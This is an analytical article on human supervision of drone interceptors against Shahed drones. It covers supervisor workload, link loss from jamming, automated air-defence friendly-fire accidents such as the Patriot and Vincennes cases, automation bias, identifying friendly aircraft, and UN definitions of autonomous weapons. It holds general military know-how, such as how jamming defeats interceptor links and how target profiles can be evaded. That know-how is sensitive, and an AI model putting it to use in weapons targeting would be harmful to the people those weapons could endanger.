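Manufacturers have a strong reason to give each person more interceptors. SkyFall's head of autonomy said the company could make 50,000 a month but that the country could not train enough skilled pilots, according to DroneXL.

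When several interceptors lock on at once, the supervisor has to divide the available time among them. If each check takes four seconds, the supervisor can check three interceptors in the 13.7 seconds of the head-on approach from 2 km, and fifteen in the chase from the same distance. In the head-on approach from 500 metres, they can't finish checking even one. These are upper limits, because they leave no time for switching between video feeds, and one doubtful target could use up the time for all the others.

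Lock-ons that arrive at random times create a queue. If each check takes s seconds and the supervisor is busy for a fraction b of the time, a standard formula gives the average wait before a check begins:

b × s / (2 × (1 − b)).

If each check takes four seconds and a lock-on occurs every eight seconds on average, the supervisor is busy half the time and the average wait before a check is two seconds. If lock-ons occur every five seconds on average, or 60% more often, the supervisor is busy 80% of the time and the average wait quadruples to eight seconds. With the check itself, the average answer then takes 12 seconds, so many answers would come too late in a 15-second approach.

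Ukraine's official count for October averages about 230 Shaheds and decoys a day, or one every six minutes across the whole country. A few supervisors could easily handle that if the drones were evenly spaced, but Russia often sends them in groups, so a crew large enough for the average rate may be too small during a raid.

If each attack needs approval, the queue limits attacks to the rate at which the supervisor can review them. If the supervisor has only a veto, extra interceptors still attack, but a human checks a smaller share of the attacks. The supervisor is out of the loop for all but the few interceptors they are watching.

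### When the link fails

If jamming cuts the link, the supervisor has no time to stop the attack, even in a slow chase. Russia's Volna Kupol Garant system can suppress Starlink signals over 20 square kilometres, according to Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov in Euromaidan Press' *Russia has found way to jam Starlink and take down Ukraine’s drones* (2026). If that area is a circle, it is about 5 km across. A satellite-controlled interceptor crossing the middle at 83 m/s would be out of contact for about a minute, nearly as long as the longest engagement in the table.

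Links can also fail without enemy interference. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports President Zelensky's statement that interceptors using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, lose contact with their operators above 100 mph (160 km/h). SpaceX denied restricting the service and blamed a technical issue, an explanation Zelensky did not believe. An ordinary Shahed cruises faster than that, so if Zelensky is right, an interceptor controlled through Starshield loses contact with its supervisor whenever it flies fast enough to catch one.

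In NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes*, pilots describe satellite connections that dropped for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h while the drones kept flying. A 15-second head-on approach could happen during one such dropout. The problem mainly affected longer-range strike drones. Frontline FPV operators told NV that their quadcopters don't use satellite links and flew as before.

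A designer has to decide in advance whether an interceptor that loses contact should break off or continue. If it breaks off, an enemy can protect its drone by jamming the link. Zelensky blames the Starshield restrictions for successful jet-drone attacks on electrical substations, an example of the damage that can follow a lost interception. An interceptor that breaks off also has to come down somewhere, and it may still be carrying explosives.

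If a drone continues its attack after losing its signal, jamming can't stop it, but nobody can correct a wrong lock-on either. The ground-attack drone in the intercepted video needs a pilot to reach the target area and confirm the target, then can attack without a signal. Russia has gone further with a version of its Molniya strike drone that has no antenna and no operator, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Ukrainian jamming can't stop that drone, and presumably Russia can't call it back.

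Which default does less harm depends on the chance p that the interceptor is following the wrong object. Let W be the harm of hitting that object and M the harm of letting a real target through. If the interceptor is equally likely to hit either, continuing does less harm on average when

p < M / (M + W).

If the wrong object would be another cheap interceptor, W may be smaller than M, and continuing the attack makes sense even if p is quite high. If hitting the wrong object would be 99 times as bad as missing a Shahed, continuing makes sense only if p is below 1%. Near an airport, W could be much higher. A single default for every place and target is therefore hard to justify, particularly while makers don't publish their error rates.

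A compromise is to let the interceptor continue for a limited time after its last contact with the supervisor. With a five-second limit, an interceptor that lost contact 500 metres from its target could complete a head-on approach but would have to abandon a chase, which takes about 16 seconds from that distance. This prevents last-moment jamming from stopping a short engagement, without leaving an old approval valid indefinitely.

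A thin cable trailed behind a drone can keep the link working, because a fibre-optic drone has no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a drone becomes useless if its cable breaks, and trailing a cable would probably be much harder for an interceptor turning sharply at 300 km/h than for a drone attacking a ground target.

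### Deciding earlier

When the last seconds of an attack are too short for a person to intervene, designers can move the human decision earlier. The strictest version requires approval for each target. An operator with a camera picture decides to attack a particular object, while one with only a radar display, such as MaXon's, decides that a track is hostile. The situation can also change after approval. In the minute it takes to catch a Shahed from 2 km behind, the Shahed flies another 3 km, possibly into airspace the operator has not checked.

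The supervisor can instead set limits on area and duration before launch, and let the software attack anything that matches its target profile within those limits. To decide well, they need to know what else will be flying there, which is a different question from whether a particular drone is hostile.

Tight limits on area and time can greatly reduce the number of other aircraft an interceptor could encounter. The fastest P1-SUN has a range of 30 km and can fly for 15 minutes. A circle with that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometres, while one with a 5 km radius covers less than 80. If the supervisor also cuts the time to two minutes, the product of area and time falls by a factor of 270. With other aircraft spread evenly, the number the interceptor could encounter would fall by about the same factor. However, targets can escape across the boundary. A jet-powered drone at 400 km/h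 crosses the smaller circle in 90 seconds.

Time limits and geographic boundaries still work when the link to the supervisor fails. Time limits are more dependable, because a drone can keep time by itself but may need satellite navigation to stay within a boundary, and an enemy can jam that too.

A narrow target profile restricts what the interceptor may attack. The person who approves the profile is approving a category of target, possibly months before the flight, without seeing any of the objects the software will later match to it. A minimum speed of 150 km/h would exclude most birds and slow reconnaissance drones, but not light aircraft or friendly interceptors, which have to fly at least as fast as their targets. Adding shape to the profile would help distinguish those from Shaheds. But the narrower the profile, the more easily Russia can defeat it by changing the drone's design, as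 it has already changed the Shahed's speed.

Manufacturers could also state the last moment at which an operator can cancel. This would tell operators how long their veto will work, though it would not give them another decision. Brave1's statement that MaXon's operator can cancel at any moment can't be literally true, because every aircraft needs time to turn. After the operator presses the button, the command, the motors' response and a ten-metre turn take about 0.9 seconds in total. The deadline would therefore be about 30 metres from an ordinary Shahed in the chase, 120 metres from one head-on, and 190 metres from a jet-powered drone head-on. The operator would have to start checking well before that.

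An outside tester could measure such a deadline by sending cancel commands at different distances and recording how often the interceptor still hit. Showing the operator a countdown in flight is harder, because it requires the distance to the target and the closing speed, and a single camera measures neither well. Ground radar could supply both while the link works. Otherwise, the designer would have to assume the fastest likely target and end the countdown early.

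## What goes wrong when people supervise automated air defence?

Navies and armies gave software control of air-defence weapons decades before anyone built an interceptor drone. These weapons are larger and far more expensive, but their crews have much the same job as drone operators, which is to watch software pick out and attack aircraft and to step in when it is wrong. Accidents with these weapons have killed allied aircrew and hundreds of airline passengers. The inquiries into those accidents are far more detailed than anything published about interceptor drones' mistakes.

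### The Phalanx gun

Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as their last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, one radar searches for objects flying towards the ship, and a computer compares their speed and course with preset limits. If an object meets them, a second radar tracks it and the gun opens fire. That radar also follows the bullets, so the computer can correct the aim during the burst. The gun stops when the target breaks up or turns away, and the search resumes. A sailor can make the gun hold fire but doesn't have to approve the shot, so the sailor is on the loop.

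The Phalanx classifies objects by how they move and cannot distinguish friendly aircraft, so crews have to keep them out of its range or turn off the automatic mode. In a 1996 exercise, an American A-6 was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* to shoot at. An officer gave the order to fire at the target while the aircraft was still in range, and the Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived.

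War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* cites ship self-defence as a task where a human in the loop can make the results worse, because the weapon has to react faster than people can. This is reasonable for missiles skimming over open sea, where few friendly aircraft fly fast and straight at a ship, but Patriot crews in Iraq used similar automation with many friendly aircraft overhead.

### The loss of the Tornado

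The American Patriot system fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, so the person is only on the loop.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley (*Patriot Wars*, 2017) that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace, where misidentification is more likely. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, found that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an attack.

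At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and fired when no reply came.

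The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send the encrypted IFF signal, but it had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them.

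The crew's IFF check was also less independent than it seemed, because Patriot's software counts the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew sent the signal and got no reply, they were largely repeating evidence the software had already used to choose the symbol on their screen.

Accounts differ on how long the Patriot crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army training website, counts three minutes from the software's classification of the aircraft to its destruction, which would include the missile's flight. The British board of inquiry's figure of about one minute is probably the best estimate, because the board had witness statements and the Tornado's data recorder.

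The British board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board also blamed the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which covered types from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have. The American inquiry found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible, because the British board counted those rules among the causes.

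### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted each target checked again before an attack. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to ready their launchers. In Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the predicted meeting point, the missile switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

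The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain what they had hit. In either version, several people shared the mistake, all relying on the same false track. Adding more people to a decision helps only if some of them have other information.

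The standby rule put a human in the loop, because no missile could launch until a person acted. But the officer who acted didn't realise that the order amounted to approval. An army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence against the track looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

### How a rare error became a common one

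The Patriot crews had good reason to trust their system. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights.

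Yet two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* puts the share at three in twelve by including an American F-16 that a Patriot radar locked on to. The F-16's pilot destroyed the radar, but the Patriot did not fire, so 18% is the better measure of wrong shots.

The rare error made up a large share of the attacks because there were so many more friends than enemies. If r is the number of friendly aircraft for every enemy, e the chance of attacking a friendly one and h the chance of attacking an enemy, the share of attacks that are against friends is

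r × e / (r × e + h).

In Iraq, r was about 4,600, e about 1 in 20,000 and h was 1, which gives the 18%. The same formula applies to drone interceptors. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise software that would attack 1% of friendly drones as 99% accurate on them. If the software would also attack 90% of enemy drones, and ten friendly drones are in the air for every enemy one, a tenth of its attacks are on friendly drones.

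### When the software is right

People can also override correct information. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter would. Four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire.

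*Machine Failing* traces part of the confusion to the display, which showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. An engineer had asked for such an indicator during development but was overruled. A reconstruction of the incident suggests that Aegis may also have caused confusion by automatically giving the airliner a new track number and assigning its old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked about the old number would have been told that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the Navy aircraft. An interceptor drone's lock can likewise move to a different object without the operator noticing.

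The frigate *Sides*, which was nearby and received the same radar data, held its fire because its captain thought the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how people control air-defence systems, makes this comparison. The comparison is good evidence that human judgement can prevent such a disaster, though the *Vincennes*, unlike the *Sides*, was fighting gunboats at the time.

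Bode and Watts catalogued the automated functions of 28 air-defence systems and examined four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. Besides Patriot and Aegis, these were the Buk that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, and the Iranian Tor that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176. The Buk's launch vehicle was apparently operating alone, without the command vehicle and large radar that normally support it. The Tor's operator reportedly sought permission to fire but couldn't get through, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, both crews were cut off from information about the wider airspace.

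Bode and Watts argue that step-by-step automation has turned operators from controllers into monitors, and that armed forces have come to accept this as normal. For control to be meaningful, they say, an operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around it, and be able to question its output. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these three conditions well. The study deals with disasters, so it shows how supervision fails but not how often. It also doesn't always settle how much automation was to blame, because it is unclear whether the Buk and the Tor were in automatic mode.

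### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not alert them to it, or to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for both errors in 1999. They gave 80 students a simulated flying task that involved watching several gauges. Half had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always accurate.

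Students in a laboratory have less training than a missile crew and much less to lose, so the percentages themselves don't apply to missile crews. But the students had a reliable second source of information in front of them, which the missile crew in the Tornado case lacked, and most still went along with the computer.

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engines. They noticed about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability alternated between good and poor. Participants who had nothing else to do noticed most failures in either case. This is discouraging for plans to give one pilot several interceptors, because the pilot would be busy and the software's reliability would probably be constant.

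### Would better training prevent these errors?

There is a lot of evidence that the Patriot crews were badly prepared, and one could argue that better training and procedures would have prevented these losses. After the 1991 Gulf War, the army cut its Patriot crews' training and used less experienced crews. It admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft. According to Bode and Watts, the person who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh from training.

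The army then changed its software and procedures, and tested them with a Patriot unit around 2006. The test included a new command post, because the army had concluded that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves. Hawley, whose team took part, reports that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". The unit's soldiers had not received the training they needed, as they completed the scheduled sessions without reaching the performance targets. The test therefore shows that the army found good training hard to deliver even after two fatal accidents and several inquiries, but it does not prove that such training fails.

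A decade later, Hawley wrote that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, but they changed jobs before they became experts. In another article, *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley noted that the army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode.

*Machine Failing* doubts that more experienced crews would have reduced the risk much, since they would have had little time or information to overrule the software. This is convincing for the Tornado, because an expert would have seen the same symbol and received no identification reply either. It is less convincing for the F/A-18, because an officer who remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode would not have ordered the launchers to ready. Even in that case, a display that warned "this order will fire" might have worked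 better than another month of training.

Removing automation would not eliminate the errors either. The American research organisation CNA (2018) attributes about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, often by people looking directly at their targets. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 17% of US casualties came from friendly fire. A fair test would therefore compare an automated interceptor with a tired pilot looking at a poor picture, but nobody has published error rates for both.

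### What an interceptor drone can hit by mistake

The most likely wrong target is a friendly drone. Ukraine and Russia both fly many small quadcopters that look much alike, and interceptors from neighbouring crews may chase the same Shahed. In their account of the P1-SUN course, Bower and Martire call identifying friendly forces a difficult challenge, particularly where crews defend overlapping areas. The tasks they list for the final flying test cover assembly, navigation, arming and a safe return, but not telling a friendly drone from an enemy one. A pilot could therefore pass without showing how they would handle a doubtful target.

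Crewed aircraft are the most serious case. Ukraine's F-16s and interceptors hunt the same jet-powered drones, so they may be in the same airspace at the same time. A small interceptor might struggle to catch a fighter, but helicopters and light aircraft are slower.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks, according to U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The shots reportedly came from a Kuwaiti fighter rather than an automated battery on the ground. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that a single jet fired three missiles as Iranian drones were entering the country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18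 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* gives a similar account from its own sources. Those sources are anonymous, and the reports date from the first days of the investigation. If they are right, a trained pilot made the same mistake three times within minutes while drones and friendly jets were in the same airspace.

Birds and civilian drones are less of a problem at the front than elsewhere. An interceptor that chases a bird, as the Delft aeroplane may have done, wastes a few thousand dollars and leaves a gap in the defence. Near a city or an airport in peacetime, most small drones in the air may be civilian, and harmless objects could outnumber hostile ones by as much as they did over Iraq.

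### Why cheap drones rarely identify themselves

A military aircraft carries a transponder that answers IFF signals. Fitting one to every small drone would add cost, weight and power consumption to an aircraft that may fly only once. The transponder's signals would also help an enemy find the drone. Drones regularly crash behind enemy lines, where the enemy could recover the encryption equipment and try to imitate its replies.

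Even a good transponder can identify a friendly aircraft only if it answers, so a silent aircraft may be friendly too. Suppose 100 friendly drones and ten enemy drones are in an area, and 5% of the friendly transponders fail. Fifteen drones don't answer, and five of them are friendly. A crew that treats every silent drone as hostile would misidentify a third of them, even though 95% of the friendly transponders work. Jamming would make this worse, since it can silence many friendly drones at once.

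Friendly drones could instead report their positions to a shared map through their control links. This is cheaper because the drones already have radios, but if a drone loses its link, it disappears from the map and nobody can steer it out of the way.

Recognition by camera doesn't help when both sides fly the same model. Coloured markings could help at close range, but not when the whole drone is a few pixels wide, and the enemy can copy them.

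### Keeping friendly aircraft apart

Since the aircraft cannot reliably identify each other, commanders try to keep them apart. They give each crew a zone, reserve corridors or altitudes for friendly flights, and tell neighbouring units who is launching and when. An interceptor crew can then treat an unknown drone in its zone as probably hostile because no friendly one should be there.

This works only if everybody has the same plan. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for returning aircraft when Patriot shot it down. According to the British Ministry of Defence, the planners who wrote that procedure had not considered where the Patriot batteries were. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but the crew could not use it because they did not know theirs had failed. The Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on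 the battlefield, and recommended safe return corridors and better data sharing between air-defence systems.

Interceptor crews have some advantages over that battery, since Ukrainian situation centres combine data from dozens of radars. But radar misses many small drones, so a friendly quadcopter may not appear on the shared picture. A chase can also easily cross into a neighbouring crew's zone, since an interceptor flying at 83 m/s covers about 5 km in a minute. Making crews stop at the boundary lets some Shaheds escape, but letting them continue means the neighbouring crew has to know that the interceptor is coming.

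Bower and Martire think interceptor defence needs many crews with overlapping coverage of the same area. They report that only about six to eight drones can operate in one area before their radio channels become badly congested. Better radios would remove that limit and allow a denser defence, but crews would need to coordinate more because there would be more friendly drones near each target.

### Missing figures on friendly losses

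Neither Ukraine nor Russia publishes how many of its own drones its interceptors destroy. The Patriot figure of 18% is no substitute, because it comes from eleven engagements in which crews were watching for missiles.

The armed forces may not know how many of their own drones they shoot down. Someone investigates when a crewed aircraft fails to return, but when a small drone's video cuts out, its pilot may blame jamming, a dead battery or enemy fire, while the interceptor's crew records a kill. The mistake would emerge only if someone compared the two crews' recordings and found that they matched in time and place. An army could routinely do this for a sample of interceptions, which would give a far better estimate than waiting for crews to report their own errors.

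### Decoys and recognition errors

Attackers use decoys to exploit the crew's need to decide quickly. Attacking a decoy wastes an interceptor and some of the crew's time, but a Shahed that the crew mistakes for a decoy and ignores may reach its target. The second error is usually worse, so it makes sense to attack most doubtful objects in airspace that contains only enemy drones. The same policy is dangerous where friendly drones fly, because some of the doubtful objects will be friendly.

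Designers face this trade-off when they write a target profile. The broad criteria in Patriot's software were meant to cover every anti-radiation missile, but they also matched a descending Tornado. Bode and Watts point out that with narrow criteria, the system may ignore a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle than expected. The Cove concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. Russia's changes to the Shahed give designers another reason to broaden a profile.

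A confidence score can also mislead the supervisor. Software trained to recognise Shaheds can give a high score to a friendly drone with a similar outline, because the score measures resemblance to a Shahed. Testers need to show the software friendly aircraft, birds and civilian drones from many angles and count how often it would attack them. A test that contains only enemy drones cannot reveal this error, however many videos it uses.

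### Falling debris

A correct attack can still hurt people below. The target may fall with explosives and fuel on board, and the interceptor's remains fall too. In 1983, a Phalanx on the American frigate *Antrim* hit a target drone in an exercise. Wreckage bounced off the sea, struck the ship and killed a civilian instructor.

Debris keeps some of the target's forward speed, so an interception over open fields could drop wreckage on the edge of a town ahead. Without air resistance, a piece falling from 1,000 metres would take about 14 seconds to land, and a piece of a Shahed flying at 51 m/s would travel roughly 730 metres forward in that time. Air resistance shortens this distance, especially for light pieces, though wind can carry them further.

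A supervisor with time to spare can influence where the debris lands. Delaying the attack by ten seconds moves the point of impact about 500 metres along the Shahed's route, which could be enough to clear a village. But a delay also brings the Shahed closer to its target and leaves the interceptor less battery for a second attempt. Over a dense city, there may be no good place to hit it, and the defenders must compare the likely damage from wreckage with that from an intact drone. Interceptor crews are better placed well outside the city, where they can attack before the Shahed reaches it.

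### Which errors a supervisor can catch

A supervisor can catch an error in flight only if something visible contradicts the software, the link works and there is still time to act. Choosing the wrong radar track may meet these conditions, because the camera eventually shows the object. Seeing no object can also reveal an error. If the Patriot crews had needed to see a ballistic missile before firing, the ghost track would have failed that check. Such a check is impractical against real ballistic missiles, but it is practical for a drone that can follow a Shahed while the operator looks.

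| Error | What could reveal it in flight? | What would prevent it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator selects the wrong radar track | The camera shows a different kind of aircraft | Check the track against known friendly flights |
| Radar shows a target that does not exist | The camera finds nothing at the expected place | Test nearby radars together |
| Lock moves to another object | The marker jumps on the screen, if the supervisor is looking | Keep other friendly aircraft away |
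| Target is a friendly drone of the same model | Usually nothing in the picture | Separate zones and share launch times |
| Target profile is too broad | The picture contradicts the label, if it is clear enough | Test the profile on friendly and civilian aircraft |
| Operator does not realise that a command will fire | Perhaps nothing until the attack begins | Make the effect of each command obvious |
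| Debris would fall on people | The map shows what lies ahead | Choose where interceptions may take place |

The hardest case for a supervisor is a friendly drone of the same model as the enemy's. It looks and moves like an enemy drone and may give no identifying signal, so the supervisor could not identify it from the camera picture even with unlimited time. The interceptor's crew has to ask someone who knows where friendly drones are flying, and they need the answer before the chase begins, while there is still time to ask.

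Crews need practice at finding the errors that are visible. Parasuraman's experiment suggests that people watch automation more carefully when they have seen it fail. Instructors could mix recordings of wrong lock-ons, empty tracks and friendly drones into simulator sessions without warning, and count how many each operator stops. They should also count the correct attacks each operator cancels, because an operator who cancelled every attack would stop all the errors but intercept no Shaheds.

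## Does an interceptor that homes by itself count as an autonomous weapon?

Most interceptors in use today do not count as autonomous weapons under the best-known definitions, because a person chooses the particular drone to attack, even though the interceptor then steers itself. An interceptor does count if people give it only a description of what to attack and its software finds something that fits. Some designs are harder to classify, including MaXon's, which attacks a radar track that an operator has chosen.

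No treaty bans autonomous weapons as such, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A future treaty would not necessarily ban an interceptor that counts as autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but its working paper (ICRC, 2026) would still allow the use of autonomous weapons against objects that are military by nature. In the United States, classifying a weapon as autonomous can already mean that senior officials must review it before the armed forces develop or field it.

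### Three definitions

The newest definition comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body in Geneva that has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down".

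Paragraph 25 of that report describes what a LAWS is. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, quotes its main sentence in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That sentence covers weapons and other technology "operating together" that are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. The engagement must be of a kind that "results in loss of life". Sub-paragraphs deal with targets that people have chosen in advance and with uses that kill nobody.

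Under Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, a weapon is autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) takes this wording from the January 2023 version. *So just what is a killer robot* quotes the original 2012 version, which had "a human operator". The change makes no difference, because the newer version defines an operator as a person.

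The ICRC similarly defines autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The ICRC (2026) adds that the user cannot choose "or even know" the specific target, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike, and the ICRC (2021) said this in nearly the same words.

| | GGE, paragraph 25 | US Directive 3000.09 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the weapon do? | Identify, select and engage a target | Select and engage targets | Select and engage targets |
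| What is missing? | Intervention by a human operating the system | Further intervention by an operator after activation | Human intervention |
| When does a self-guiding weapon fall outside? | When people have determined the specific target or group | When it is meant to attack only targets or groups that an operator selected | When the user chooses the specific target, time and place |
| Must it be able to kill? | Yes | No | No |
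| What force does the definition have? | None in law; it is a working description | Binds the US defence department | None in law; it is the ICRC's position |

### What the GGE chair put on record

On the last evening, before the group adopted paragraph 25, its chair read out how delegates had understood the paragraph. The source for his statement is a machine-made United Nations transcript, which is not an official record. Such transcripts contain obvious mistakes. In one (United Nations, 2026), the name of the chair, Robert in den Bosch, appears as "Enden Bosch". The general sense of the statement is therefore more reliable than its exact wording.

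According to the transcript, the chair said the test is what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The chair added that the group had considered proposals to take those into account but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore can't exclude an interceptor from paragraph 25 by describing its ability to search for targets as a secondary feature.

The chair also explained that paragraph 25 still applies if people set only the characteristics of potential targets and the system determines which objects to attack. It does not apply if the people planning, ordering or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets", which in the chair's example was a particular formation they had identified.

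These two understandings are hard to combine because a drone's capabilities stay the same from one flight to the next, while whether a person has determined the target can vary between attacks. Suppose an interceptor can either follow an object that its pilot marks or search for Shaheds by itself, and its crew uses only the first mode in a particular attack. The drone still has the capability that paragraph 25 describes, but a person has determined its target.

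The exclusion for specific targets probably takes priority, since otherwise it could never apply to a drone that also had a search mode. But then whether the same drone counts as a LAWS depends on how it is used each time. That may be workable for a rule about how soldiers use weapons, but it would be very awkward for a rule about which weapons a state may build or export, because an inspector would have to classify the drone before it was used.

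### The dispute over specific targets

Delegates spent much of the final week arguing about this exclusion. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript of the session on the afternoon of 31 August, records Ireland calling it a loophole. Ireland was concerned that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil had proposed that people also be required to determine the moment and circumstances of the attack.

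Israel objected the next day, according to another machine-generated United Nations transcript. It argued that the essential question is who determines the target, because a person who does so has made the critical judgement. China pointed out that some weapons since the First World War have been activated passively, so their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement. Requiring people to determine that moment would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition. Singapore added that nobody can determine the circumstances of an attack in advance, since the weather may change and the enemy may react. It suggested that people should only have to consider the expected circumstances.

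The understandings that the chair read out cover who determines the target but don't mention timing or circumstances. That omission could matter a lot for an interceptor, because a Shahed flying at 51 m/s travels about 30 km during a ten-minute interceptor flight. On Israel's view, the decision that matters is the operator's selection of the Shahed at the start, whereas on Ireland's view that decision matters less by the time the interceptor arrives, particularly if the radar has lost the Shahed in between.

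Another disagreement was over whether to write "specific group of targets" or "group of specific targets". Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia and the ICRC preferred the latter. Bangladesh explained that "specific group of targets" could let a machine choose individual targets within a broader category, whereas "group of specific targets" makes clear that a person has determined each one.

Norway gave examples of how it understood the exclusion. An enemy vehicle with a known licence plate is a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group, even if nobody has singled out each tank. Three known enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, because they are not in the same place at the same time.

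The chair's statement uses the wording that Bangladesh opposed. So if a crew sends an interceptor against a formation of five Shaheds, the software can choose which one to hit without bringing the interceptor under paragraph 25. This is harmless if the formation contains only attack drones and decoys. But if a neighbouring crew's interceptor has flown into the formation to attack it, the software might target that interceptor instead, and the chair's explanation doesn't settle whether it counts as part of the group.

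### Where does the weapon end?

An interceptor like MaXon's can't find a distant target without radar, so it is unclear which equipment makes up the "system". Earlier drafts covered only technology "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which Sari takes to mean components the weapon needs to work. On that reading, a weather station that may help a missile battery is not included, because the battery can fire without it.

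The adopted phrase, "operating together", is looser. The chair said it conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third machine may attack, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that, read literally, paragraph 25 could cover equipment just because it can contribute. On that reading, every radar that feeds a Ukrainian situation centre could be part of an autonomous weapon if it might supply a track to an interceptor that chooses its own target.

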